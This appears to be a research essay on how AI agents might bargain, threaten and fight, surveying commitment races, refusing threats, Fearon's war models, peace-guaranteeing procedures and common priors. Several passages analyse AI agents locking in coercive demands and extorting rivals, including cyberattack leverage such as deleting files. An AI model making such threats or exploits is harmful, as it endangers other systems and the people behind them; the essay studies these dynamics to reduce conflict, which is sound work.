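Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could go wrong for "consequentialists", his term for agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. The agent that commits first can therefore gain a lot at the expense of those that commit later, so they all want to commit as soon as possible.

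When agents can predict each other, an agent can win the race to commit before it has committed. If one agent predicts on Monday that another will commit on Wednesday, and gives way, the other has already won. So an agent can lose the race just by thinking about what others will do. This gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much, when it is also most likely to choose badly.

DiGiovanni gives an example of two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but verifying what the other has done takes time. An AI that saw the other's commitment first would presumably settle for 40%. Instead, each locks in its demand before it can verify the other's, and they then discover that the demands add up to 120%.

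Each AI might risk committing if it thinks the other is unlikely to do the same. Suppose that the AIs would split the resource evenly if neither committed, and that both would get nothing from a conflict. Let r be one AI's estimate of the probability that the other will lock in its demand before either can see what the other has done. Committing is worth 60(1 − r) to it on average, and waiting is worth 40r + 50(1 − r), so committing is better whenever r is below 20%. Two AIs that each put r at 10% will both commit, and both will get nothing. This can happen even if the AIs are entirely deterministic, because they don't know enough about each other when they decide.

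Two AIs could avoid this conflict if each had a clause cancelling its demand when the other turned out to have made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni explains why an AI might leave this clause out. If the other AI knows about it, it can lock in a high demand, even 90% instead of 60%, and wait for the first AI to back down. This is like Chicken, where a driver gains no advantage from throwing out the steering wheel if he can put it back on. So even if both AIs had the clause, each could gain by removing its own.

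Defensive commitments can cause the same trouble. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs modify themselves to punish bullies severely, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard accounts of a reasonable split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

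Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units. The first values every unit, while the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 67 and the second 33, because each then gets two-thirds of its maximum. If the first AI considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair and the second considers the Nash solution fair, they demand 67 and 50 units, a total of 117, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

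Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents could be this foolish, because they may have to make their commitments early, before they are as wise as they will later become. He also answers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, he says, whereas an AI can do it by changing its code, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that it deserves much more thought.

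*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from 2025, shows how hard it is to be confident about this topic. The post originally argued that an agent could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. That leaves the more modest claim that, if both sides race and their demands overlap a little, the proposed method could stop the overlap from turning into a disaster.

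### Never giving in

Threateners benefit from racing to make threats only because some Targets give in. Several writers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, have defended a policy close to never giving in.

Causal decision theory has an agent compare what its possible acts would cause from now on, so if Threatener is sure to punish a refusal, Target should pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues against this theory. It points out that, under the same theory, someone building an agent that might face blackmail should build one that refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts the refusal won't make the threat. The paper favors "updateless" theories, in which an agent chooses the best policy for the whole situation before it updates on its observations, then follows that policy whatever it has observed. Arbital's reference entry *Updateless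 decision theories* lists resistance to simple forms of blackmail among their features.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a related argument for refusing threats. Their agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer, both when it chooses and when others predict its choice. They illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor that is right 99% of the time has prepared two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the money is already in place. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent takes only the second box, because the prediction depends on the same procedure as the choice. By their calculation it can expect $990,000, against $11,000 for taking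 both. A Target that reasons this way will treat its refusal as affecting whether Threatener makes the threat.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that in the running game Threatener misjudges Target with probability e and punishes any refusal. A Target that always refuses is threatened only when Threatener misjudges it, so it loses 10e on average. A Target that always pays is threatened unless Threatener misjudges it, so it loses 5(1 − e) on average. Refusing is better as long as e is below 1/3.

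But a policy of refusing helps Target only if Threatener acts on its prediction. Suppose a fraction f of the Threateners that Target might meet have already committed to threatening everyone and punishing every refusal. The rest predict perfectly and threaten only those who would pay. Refusing deters the predictors but not the committed Threateners, so Target loses 10f on average by refusing, compared with 5 by paying. Refusing is therefore better only if f is below 1/2. If the threatened harm is 50 instead of 10, f must be below 1/10.

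Defenders of the policy can reply that f depends on what Targets do. A principal builds a Threatener that punishes everyone because it expects to gain from doing so, and in the running game it gains only if more than 2/7 of Targets give in. If nearly all Targets refused, principals would have little reason to build such Threateners, and few would exist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) makes a simple version of this point: blackmailers would probably leave an AI alone if they believed that it would never give in, even when it found the threat credible. A Target that gives in to any Threatener stubborn enough gives principals a reason to build stubborn ones. This is probably the best argument for refusing.

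Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this has no bearing on a Target that has already received the threat. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Someone known to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed, but this person already has been and can't change that. He also points out that a causal decision theorist who is proud or vengeful enough would deter blackmailers just as well. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. The dispute is largely about which choices count as rational. A principal can set it aside because it is designing an agent before any threat arrives, and both sides could agree that it should build one that refuses.

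A principal also can't set aside the objection in DiGiovanni (2023), *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that the other agent may not respond to the policy at all. A Target that refuses unconditionally relies on Threatener to adapt, but Target has chosen not to adapt to Threatener because it doesn't want Threatener to exploit it. Threatener may reason the same way and make its demands unconditional, expecting many Targets to comply.

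Updateless reasoning doesn't remove this problem. As DiGiovanni notes, two updateless agents will both ignore information that would weaken their bargaining position, including each other's demands. They are then playing simultaneous Chicken, where each has a reason to drive on if it thinks the other will probably swerve. The defenders' point about incentives has the same gap, because it works only if the principals who build Threateners expect most Targets to refuse. If they expect most Targets to pay, they will build Threateners that punish every refusal, and a Target that refuses will suffer for their mistake.

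DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He also expects very aggressive demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But an AI with unusual values might think an aggressive demand is worth the risk. A demand can be a good bet for the agent making it and still lead to an outcome both sides regret.

A softer policy is to reject unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose the fair share of 100 is 50, and the other agent demands 60. If the first agent accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, the other gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more. In the running game, Target could give in just under 2/7 of the time and still make threats unprofitable. Against a Threatener that punishes refusal regardless, this would reduce Target's average loss from 10 to about 8.6. But the policy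 deliberately adds chance to the game, and it too deters only agents that respond to it.

In practice, refusers also have to tell threats apart from hard bargaining, which is difficult without an agreed baseline. They then have to judge whether Threatener's decision depended on a prediction about them. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory takes such dependencies as given, and they call working them out perhaps its largest open problem.

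### Careful commitments

Agents that are determined to commit early could at least commit to something less extreme. Clifton sketches this idea under the name "careful commitments". In the sketch, two agents with commitment devices both want a prize worth 1. Each can commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the whole prize, or to carrying it out only if the other rejects a particular split.

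An agent will prefer the milder commitment if the split is better than the payoff it expects from the original contest. That payoff is hard to estimate because Chicken has more than one equilibrium. Clifton suggests using the equilibrium in which both agents randomise. With the Chicken payoffs given earlier, each agent makes the extreme commitment with probability 1/10, which leaves the other indifferent between committing and not committing. Both commit in one game out of 100, and each agent loses 0.1 on average.

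Any split of the prize is better than that for both of them, so they still have to choose one. Clifton proposes using a standard bargaining solution, such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. If both agents use the same solution, each will prefer committing to that split over playing the original game, and neither will have to carry out its threat. The idea doesn't require certainty about who has a commitment device, because if the stakes are high enough, agents that do have one will still face payoffs like those in Chicken.

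Clifton acknowledges that the mechanism is brittle because it relies on a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently. If one agent calculates its share as 0.51 and the other calculates its own as 0.50, each is committed to punishing the other over a hundredth of the prize. Clifton suggests that agents could instead commit to a more flexible procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, or agree to renegotiate if bargaining fails.

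DiGiovanni discusses a procedure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky that would tolerate some disagreement about fairness. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. It then offers a series of fallbacks that are worse for both sides but reduce its own share more, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two series should meet, and neither agent gains by starting with a larger demand.

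Getting both agents to take part is difficult. In DiGiovanni's example, a misaligned AI opts out because it is confident that its counterpart will back down in an ordinary contest, doesn't mind conflict very much, and suspects that the counterpart will demand more once the procedure has made the worst outcome unlikely. Clifton's careful commitments could fail for a similar reason. An agent sure it will win the race expects 1 from the original contest, not −0.1, and no split of the prize can offer it more.

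## Threats under chance and private information

Agents that can predict each other avoid carrying out threats only if nothing happens by chance and at least one of them knows how the other will respond. Most real encounters will meet neither condition. In these encounters, agents will carry out some of their threats even if they have a common prior. With a common prior, the agents assign the same probabilities to each other's possible types and each knows that the other does, so neither starts out misjudging what the other believes.

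### Gambling on Target's resolve

Suppose Threatener has to bind itself before it learns what kind of Target it faces. In the running game, 60% of Targets give in to a threat they know is real. The other 40% refuse because, like the Target with an audience in the earlier example, they would lose 12 by paying any amount. Both agents know these percentages, but only Target knows which kind it is.

Target can see that the threat is real, so Threatener expects 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2 from making the threat and 0 from staying silent. It makes the threat every time and has to carry it out 40% of the time.

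In this example, Threatener is right about the odds, Target is right about the threat, and each does what is best for itself given what it knows. So a common prior does not by itself prevent agents from carrying out threats.

Threatener's willingness to gamble depends heavily on how much it would lose by punishing Target. If it would lose 2, it needs the chance of success to be above 2/7, or about 29%. If it would lose 20, the chance must be above 80%. If it would lose only 0.5, a chance of about 9% is enough, so it would keep making threats even if nine Targets in ten refused. This is worrying for AI agents because some software attacks, such as deleting another system's files, may leave the attacker almost no worse off.

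Threatener would do better if it could tell the Targets apart. It would threaten only those that give in, earning an average of 3 per encounter, and those that refuse would lose nothing. Every Target therefore has a strong reason to say it will refuse, whether or not that is true.

### Randomised choices

Agents can also end up in conflict because they randomise, as in the equilibrium of Chicken that Clifton uses in his sketch of careful commitments. To see where its one-in-ten figure comes from, let x be the probability that the other driver drives on. Then:

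- Swerving is worth 0 with probability 1 − x and −1 with probability x, which averages to −x.
- Driving on is worth 1 with probability 1 − x and −10 with probability x, which averages to 1 − 11x.

These are equal when x is 0.1, so neither driver can gain by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. As before, 1% of encounters end in a crash, and each driver loses 0.1 on average.

Each driver is indifferent between swerving and driving on in this equilibrium, so neither has a positive reason to drive on exactly 10% of the time. The equilibrium is still a natural guess about how two identical agents would behave, because it is the only one of the three that doesn't need them to settle who swerves. They don't have to toss coins either, because each can face the same one-in-ten chance if the other's choice depends on details it can't see.

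In equilibrium, a worse crash makes the game safer, but only if the agents adjust precisely to the stakes. If each driver loses H in a crash instead of 10, the same calculation gives x = 1/H. With a loss of 1,000, each drives on once in 1,000 encounters, they crash once in a million, and each loses only 0.001 on average. If they instead learned to drive on 10% of the time in minor disputes and kept the habit when a crash meant losing 1,000, they would crash in 1% of encounters, and each would lose 10 on average.

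Two drivers who can watch the same coin toss can always avoid crashing by letting it decide who swerves. Each then gets 0 on average, which is better than −0.1. The loser has no reason to disobey, because it gets −1 by swerving and −10 by driving on. Both drivers must accept the coin before either has committed.

In the running threat game, randomising does not lead to punishment so easily. If Threatener makes only real threats, Target does better by giving in to them, however rarely they come. Bluffing changes this. Suppose that 20% of Threateners can inflict the harm and have bound themselves to do so, while the other 80% can only pretend. A pretender loses 3 if Target refuses, perhaps because others stop dealing with it. There is then an equilibrium with the following features:

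- Every Threatener that can inflict the harm makes a threat, and so does one pretender in four. Half of all threats are then real, which is exactly Target's concession threshold, so Target is indifferent.
- Target gives in 3/8 of the time. A pretender then gets 5 × 3/8 − 3 × 5/8 = 0 from bluffing, so it is indifferent too.
- A real Threatener gets 5 × 3/8 − 2 × 5/8 = 0.625, so it prefers making the threat to staying silent.

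Half of the threats are real and Target refuses 5/8 of them, so Threateners carry out about 31% of the threats they make. Target can't refuse only the bluffs, because it can't tell them from real threats. If it always gave in, every pretender would bluff.

### Punishment under noise

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate because each would punish the other for cheating. Clifton sketches how AI agents might do this. They or their overseers first agree on how each agent should behave. Each agent then uses a "switching rule" to decide, from what it has observed, when to stop cooperating and start punishing. He gives three examples:

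- Switch if the other agent does something other than what they agreed.
- Switch if one's own rewards have averaged well below what the agreement should deliver.
- Switch if a model trained to detect cheating puts the probability that the other agent is cooperating too low.

An agent that can see everything the other sees and does can apply the rule about actions without error. Both agents can then safely adopt a grim trigger, a punishment that never ends. Neither will cheat, so the punishment will never be used. The rules about rewards and detection models rely on inference, so an agent using them will sometimes punish an innocent partner.

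Even rare false alarms become likely over many rounds. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, the chance that it gets through 100 rounds without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So there is a 63% chance that the endless punishment has begun by then. If both agents watch each other and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 87%. Better detection only postpones the problem. With one false alarm in a million rounds, the chance reaches 63% after a million rounds, which automated agents could play quickly.

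*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in cartels. Each firm in a cartel restricts its output to keep the price high, but is tempted to sell more. The firms can see the market price but not each other's output, and demand varies unpredictably, so a low price may mean a firm has cheated or just that customers are buying less. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a certain level. If it falls below that, they compete for several periods, then go back to cooperating.

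In equilibrium, no firm cheats, and the firms know this. Every price war is therefore a response to weak demand. The firms have to fight it even though they know they are punishing the innocent, because if they excused low prices, each of them would gain by cheating.

Ending the punishment after a while greatly reduces the damage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player gains 1 by cheating and loses about 1 in each round of punishment, when both defect. Suppose cheating always sets off the punishment, each round has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the players care as much about later rounds as about the present one. Two rounds of punishment are then enough to deter cheating, and the players punish in only about 2% of rounds, whereas with a grim trigger a false alarm would eventually lead them to punish in every round from then on.

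Punishment has to last longer if cheating is hard to spot. If each act of cheating has only a 20% chance of triggering punishment, the punishment has to last six rounds to deter cheating, and the players spend about 6% of their time punishing. A player can also make the trigger less sensitive, for instance by tolerating a larger shortfall in its rewards. It will then punish fewer innocent partners but miss more cheating, so the punishment again has to be longer or harsher.

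Forgiving strategies also prevent feuds. Suppose two players both use tit for tat, copying the other's last move, and one mistakes an act of cooperation for a defection. It retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting until another mistake ends the cycle. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that forgiving versions of tit for tat can do better for this reason. He also proposes agents that estimate how cooperative their partner is and roughly match it, so that a little evidence of defection reduces cooperation only a little. Clifton suggests training several forgiving punishment policies and choosing among them at random, which makes it harder for a partner to exploit any one of them.

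Agents may not learn to forgive by themselves. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, an experimental test of Green and Porter's theory and a rival one, found that participants' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones. Better monitoring helped them collude, but better information about demand did not, and may sometimes have reduced cooperation. Agents trained to imitate people might also punish permanently instead of forgiving.

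Forgiveness is also useless if the punishment is irreversible. Firms can recover from a price war, but an agent that destroys what its partner's principal values most can't undo the damage when it discovers that the alarm was false. In such cases, the agents have to make false alarms extremely rare or threaten something milder.

### Threats that leave something to chance

So far, the agents have wanted to remove chance, but Threatener may want to add it. Suppose a threatened disaster would make Target lose 1,000 and Threatener lose 200. Target would give in if it believed the threat, but it may not believe that Threatener would choose to lose 200 because Target refused a demand worth 5.

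In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a way around this called the threat that leaves something to chance. Threatener creates a risk of disaster that it can't fully control, instead of saying that it will choose disaster. Target can end the risk by complying. One of his examples is a person in a boat who wants a companion to row. The companion won't believe a threat to capsize the boat and drown them both. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if neither wants it to, so the companion has a reason to row.

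Let r be the probability that a refusal leads to disaster. Target gives in when r is above the concession threshold, which is 50% for a harm of 10 and 0.5% for a harm of 1,000. Here, r is a risk that Threatener deliberately sets, not Target's doubt about whether Threatener would follow through.

Chance also makes huge threats affordable for Threatener. If some Targets may refuse whatever the risk, Threatener has to consider what a refusal will cost it:

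| Harm to Target | Cost to Threatener | Risk needed to move Target | Chance of success Threatener needs if punishment is certain | Chance of success Threatener needs at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 98% | 17% |

If punishment were certain to follow a refusal, Threatener would make the larger threat only when almost sure it would succeed. If the chance of punishment is just over 0.5%, Threatener loses about 1 on average from a refusal, as in the smaller case. Lowering the probability of punishment therefore lets Threatener scale down a threat that would otherwise be too large to use.

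Target also loses about 5 on average by refusing in both cases. Half of all refusals end badly with the smaller harm, compared with one in 200 with the larger harm, but that one may be a catastrophe from which neither side recovers. A principal that especially wants to avoid catastrophe should find the larger harm much more alarming than the average loss alone would warrant.

Threatener also has to control the risk precisely. Suppose half of Targets would refuse anyway. Threatener then gains on average only if r is below 2.5%, but Target ignores the threat if r is below 0.5%. A Threatener that thinks the risk is 1% when it is actually 5% loses 2.5 on average. Small probabilities of rare disasters are hard to estimate, so mistakes of this size seem quite likely.

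In the boat example, the danger begins before the companion answers. When a threat works this way, even a Target that gives in may suffer the harm. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per day and Threatener demands a payment of 5. Target expects to lose 1 for each day it holds out, so holding out makes sense if it thinks Threatener will relent within five days. Threatener expects to lose only 0.2 per day, so it can wait up to 25 days for the payment. If each is unsure how long the other will last, both may wait while the risk accumulates.

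Chance helps with credibility only if Threatener can't intervene once the process has started, or has bound itself to obey the result. Suppose an AI agent does without the boat and just promises to use a random number generator that orders punishment 0.6% of the time. If the generator orders punishment, the agent will still prefer not to carry it out, because doing so would lose it 200. Using chance reduces the expected loss from committing to a threat, but Threatener still has to commit.

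### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

If agents carry out threats because they don't know enough about each other, why don't they share what they know? Fearon (1995) asks this about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Wars are costly, so states should prefer to reach the same result without fighting.

In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 or fight over it. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and fighting costs each $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A wins with probability p, and war costs A a share a of the prize and B a share b, both prefer any division that gives A between p − a and p + b of the prize to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists as long as neither state is fond of gambling and they can divide the prize finely enough, or pay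 each other to make up the difference.

Private information can make states miss this range. Suppose A can take as much of the $100 as it likes, and B must then accept or fight. A knows that war would cost it $20, but knows only that B's costs are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. If A takes $50, B always accepts. If A takes $60, B fights only if its costs are below $10, which happens 25% of the time. A then gets 0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $30 = $52.50 on average, which is more than the $50 it could get without risking war. Taking $65 would raise the risk to 37.5% and reduce A's average to about $51.90. If war cost A $40 or more, it would take $50.

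This is like Threatener's gamble, except that A can also choose how much to demand. Fearon shows that, under very general conditions, some risk of war is worthwhile for A if its own costs of fighting are low enough. The states can end up at war even if they agree completely about who would probably win.

Talking doesn't solve the problem. If B could reduce A's demand by announcing that it was willing to fight, every B would make that announcement, whatever its costs of fighting, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that, if talking doesn't itself change either side's payoffs and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

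Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the Germans knew that Russia would say so whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he didn't want to reveal how firmly Germany was backing Austria. Britain may therefore not have realised until late in the crisis that it needed to give a stronger warning.

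States also hide their strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have offered more. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and a state that reveals its plans and capabilities may lose the advantage they give it.

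AI agents could face the same problem with cyberattacks. Suppose an agent has found a flaw in a rival's systems and wants to use it as leverage. Demonstrating the flaw would let the rival fix it, but if the agent only claims to have found one, the rival has no more reason to believe the claim than the Russians had to believe Japan.

A signal can convey information if sending it requires a loss that an agent with less resolve would not accept. In the gamble on resolve above, a Target without an audience would give up at most 5 to avoid the threat, while a Target that will refuse would give up as much as 10. If Target can publicly give up 6, only Targets that would refuse will do it, and Threatener will leave them alone. They lose 6 instead of 10, and Threatener never has to carry out a threat.

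The most natural signals of resolve are dangerous. Fearon mentions mobilising troops, and concludes that a rational state may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight. Suppose Target can give up 6 only by accepting a 0.6% chance of losing 1,000. The signal still separates the two kinds of Target, but about one signal in 170 now leads to disaster.

AI agents may have safer ways to show their type. If Targets that would refuse could prove it, they would, and Threatener would infer that the others would give in. Targets without an audience would lose 5 as before, and everyone else would be better off. But Target would have to prove facts about both its code and its circumstances, such as who is watching and what they would do. It also may not want to show code that reveals its weaknesses.

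Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't commit to a settlement. Quek found in experiments that this problem mattered much more than private information when power was shifting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race between states to build superintelligent AI. It argues that both increase the risk of a pre-emptive war, but that commitment problems increase it more. This seems plausible for a race in which the winner could dominate everyone else. Private information may matter more in everyday extortion between AI agents, where the balance of power isn't about to change.

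Private information also makes it hard to predict which disputes will turn violent. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, an observer of the gamble on resolve could predict that Threatener would carry out 40% of its threats, but could not say which ones without knowing what each Target knows about itself.

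### When a procedure can guarantee peace

The risk of war in Fearon's example depends partly on the rules, which let A make a demand that B can only accept or reject. Perhaps the states could avoid war with better rules, such as several rounds of offers or a mediator. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) work out when some set of rules could guarantee peace. They assume that the states have a common prior and that either can always reject a settlement and fight.

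There are infinitely many possible rules, so Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle. A mediator who knows how each type of each state would behave under some procedure could ask both states for their types and then produce the outcome that the procedure would have led to. If a state could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained under the original procedure by acting like a different type. So every equilibrium of every procedure has an equivalent in which the states report their types truthfully. If no scheme of truthful reports can guarantee peace, then no procedure can.

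The answer depends on what the states are hiding. If both know the odds of victory but each hides its costs, peace is always possible. For example, if each side has a 50% chance of winning $100, a mediator can propose $50 each. War would give each side $50 on average, minus its costs, so both accept, however low their costs are.

But this settlement ignores resolve. Fey and Ramsay prove that a state with low costs of war can expect to do better than it would with high costs only if there is some risk of war. If claiming low costs brought a better deal without that risk, every state would claim them. An agent that is confident in its own resolve may therefore prefer a procedure that sometimes fails to prevent conflict.

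Peace is harder to guarantee if the states know each other's costs but hide their strength. Suppose each state is strong or weak with equal probability. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and states of equal strength each win half the time. A strong state doesn't know which kind it faces, so it expects to win 65% of the time. A settlement that guarantees peace must satisfy both states even if both are strong. It must also give a weak state as much as a strong one, or the weak state would pretend to be strong.

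If war costs each state $20, a strong state expects $65 − $20 = $45 from fighting, so $50 each will keep the peace. If war costs each state $10, a strong state expects $55. The two sides then need at least $110 between them, but there is only $100 to divide. No procedure can then guarantee peace, even though, whatever the states' true strengths, there is some settlement both would prefer to war.

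Fey and Ramsay's general condition has the same form. Each state's strongest type has some chance of winning a war, averaged over the opponents it might face. A procedure that guarantees peace exists if and only if the combined costs of war, as a share of the prize, are at least the sum of these two chances minus 1. In the example, 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, so the combined costs must be at least $30.

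A third party can make peace possible by covering the shortfall in a settlement. If war costs each state $10, for example, adding $10 can be enough. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might do this, though the payment could approach the value of the whole prize when war is cheap. The payment could be that large for AI agents whose attacks cost very little and whose capabilities are well hidden.

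Meeting the condition doesn't ensure peace either, because the states may not use the right procedure. Fey and Ramsay discuss a model in which one state makes a single final offer and only the other knows the odds of victory. If all the odds within some range are equally likely, the costs of war must be twice as high to keep the peace with this procedure as with the best one.

Clifton points out that the costs of conflict will probably be private too, which the hidden-strength version leaves out. He also questions the common prior. The $30 in the example depends on both states putting the chance that the other is strong at one half and agreeing on how often a strong state beats a weak one. If they disagree about these numbers, he says, it's not clear how the bargaining would go.

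## Common priors, and why AI systems may lack them

In the gamble on resolve, the bluffing equilibrium and Fey and Ramsay's condition for peace, both sides start with the same probabilities. Game theorists almost always assume this, and they have reasons to, but it's much less clear that those reasons apply to AI agents that rival companies have built separately.

### What the common prior does in an equilibrium

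The common prior assumption began as a way to stop an infinite regress. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considers two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm A's best price depends on what it believes about B's costs. It also depends on what A thinks B believes about A's costs, because that belief affects B's price. This in turn makes it depend on what A thinks B thinks A believes about B's costs, and so on.

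Harsanyi's solution was to treat the game as if a lottery took place before it. The lottery gives each firm a type, which covers its costs and how much it knows about the other firm. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. These shared odds are the common prior, and the firms can use them to work out beliefs at every level. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the same idea in terms of populations, as if someone had drawn the players at random from groups in which everyone knows the proportion of each type.

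A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery included. A strategy now tells a player what to do for each type it might turn out to be. The strategies are in equilibrium if no type of any player can do better on average by acting differently, given what the other player's types do. For two players i and j, the condition is that for every type tᵢ and every other action a that player i could take:

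Σ P(tⱼ | tᵢ) · Vᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), sⱼ(tⱼ)) ≥ Σ P(tⱼ | tᵢ) · Vᵢ(a, sⱼ(tⱼ))

Here s is a player's strategy, Vᵢ is player i's payoff (which may also depend on the types), and each sum runs over all of player j's possible types. P is the common prior, and it has no subscript because both players use it. If each player had its own prior, player i would use Pᵢ and would also need to know Pⱼ to predict what player j will do.

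In the bluffing example, P was the 20% chance that a Threatener can really inflict the harm. Both sides' strategies depend on P, so the strategies are no longer in equilibrium if the two sides start with different values for it.

### Different information and different priors

Agents with a common prior can still disagree if they have seen different things. In an example from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), two people, A and B, treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. A gets heads and B gets tails, so A puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and B puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

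Now suppose A had started out believing that the coin favours heads, as strongly as if it had already seen two heads. After they share both tosses, B's probability of heads is 1/2 and A's is 2/3. They have the same information, so their disagreement comes from their priors.

More evidence would shrink the gap. If they watch another 98 tosses together and half of all 100 come up heads, A ends up at about 51% and B at 50%. So in this example, different priors do little harm if the agents can watch the same coin for long enough.

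### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they have different information. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because both people must know the two probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows this, and so on.

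The proof starts with the smallest set of situations that is common knowledge, meaning that both people know the truth lies somewhere in it, know that they both know this, and so on. A's probability for the event is also common knowledge, so it must be the same number throughout this set. That number is therefore also the probability of the event given the whole set. The same reasoning applies to B. Since A and B have a common prior, the probability given the whole set is the same for both, so their numbers must be equal.

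Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, four states are equally likely, and the event is that the state is 1 or 4. A learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so A's probability is 1/2 either way. B learns only whether the state is 4. If the true state is 1, B's probability is 1/3. A knows this, because B would have the same probability in state 2, and B knows that A is at 1/2. But B's probability isn't common knowledge, because B can't rule out state 3, in which A wouldn't know whether B was at 1/3 or at 1.

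A and B can resolve this by telling each other their probabilities. When B announces 1/3, it becomes public that the state isn't 4. If the state were 3, A's probability would now drop to 0. A announces 1/2 again, so B learns that the state is 1 or 2 and also moves to 1/2. Aumann's result implies that people who keep exchanging their probabilities will end up agreeing.

That could help AI agents, which can talk quickly and at length, but only if they trust each other's announcements. A Target that wants to deter threats will say they are probably bluffs, whatever it really believes.

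The theorem also has conditions that Aumann's statement of it leaves out. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four things that have to be common knowledge:

- which prior the agents share;
- that each agent updates on evidence by the standard rule of conditional probability;
- that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it;
- that each agent updates only on things that are true.

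Lederman shows that relaxing any one of these conditions can let agents with the same prior disagree, even when their probabilities are common knowledge. Rival AI agents could easily fail the last condition, because one of them only has to suspect that the other has taken in false data.

### The case for a common prior

Aumann credits Harsanyi with the main argument for common priors, which is that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defends this at greater length against the objection that economists let people's tastes differ without explanation, so they should let probabilities differ too. Aumann replies that tastes are inherently personal, whereas people can have biased probabilities. We criticise wishful thinking, and we ask experts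 how likely something is, but it makes no sense to ask an expert what our own tastes should be.

Aumann also argues, on practical grounds, that models without a common prior predict very little. He illustrates this with a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses. The table shows the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
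| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

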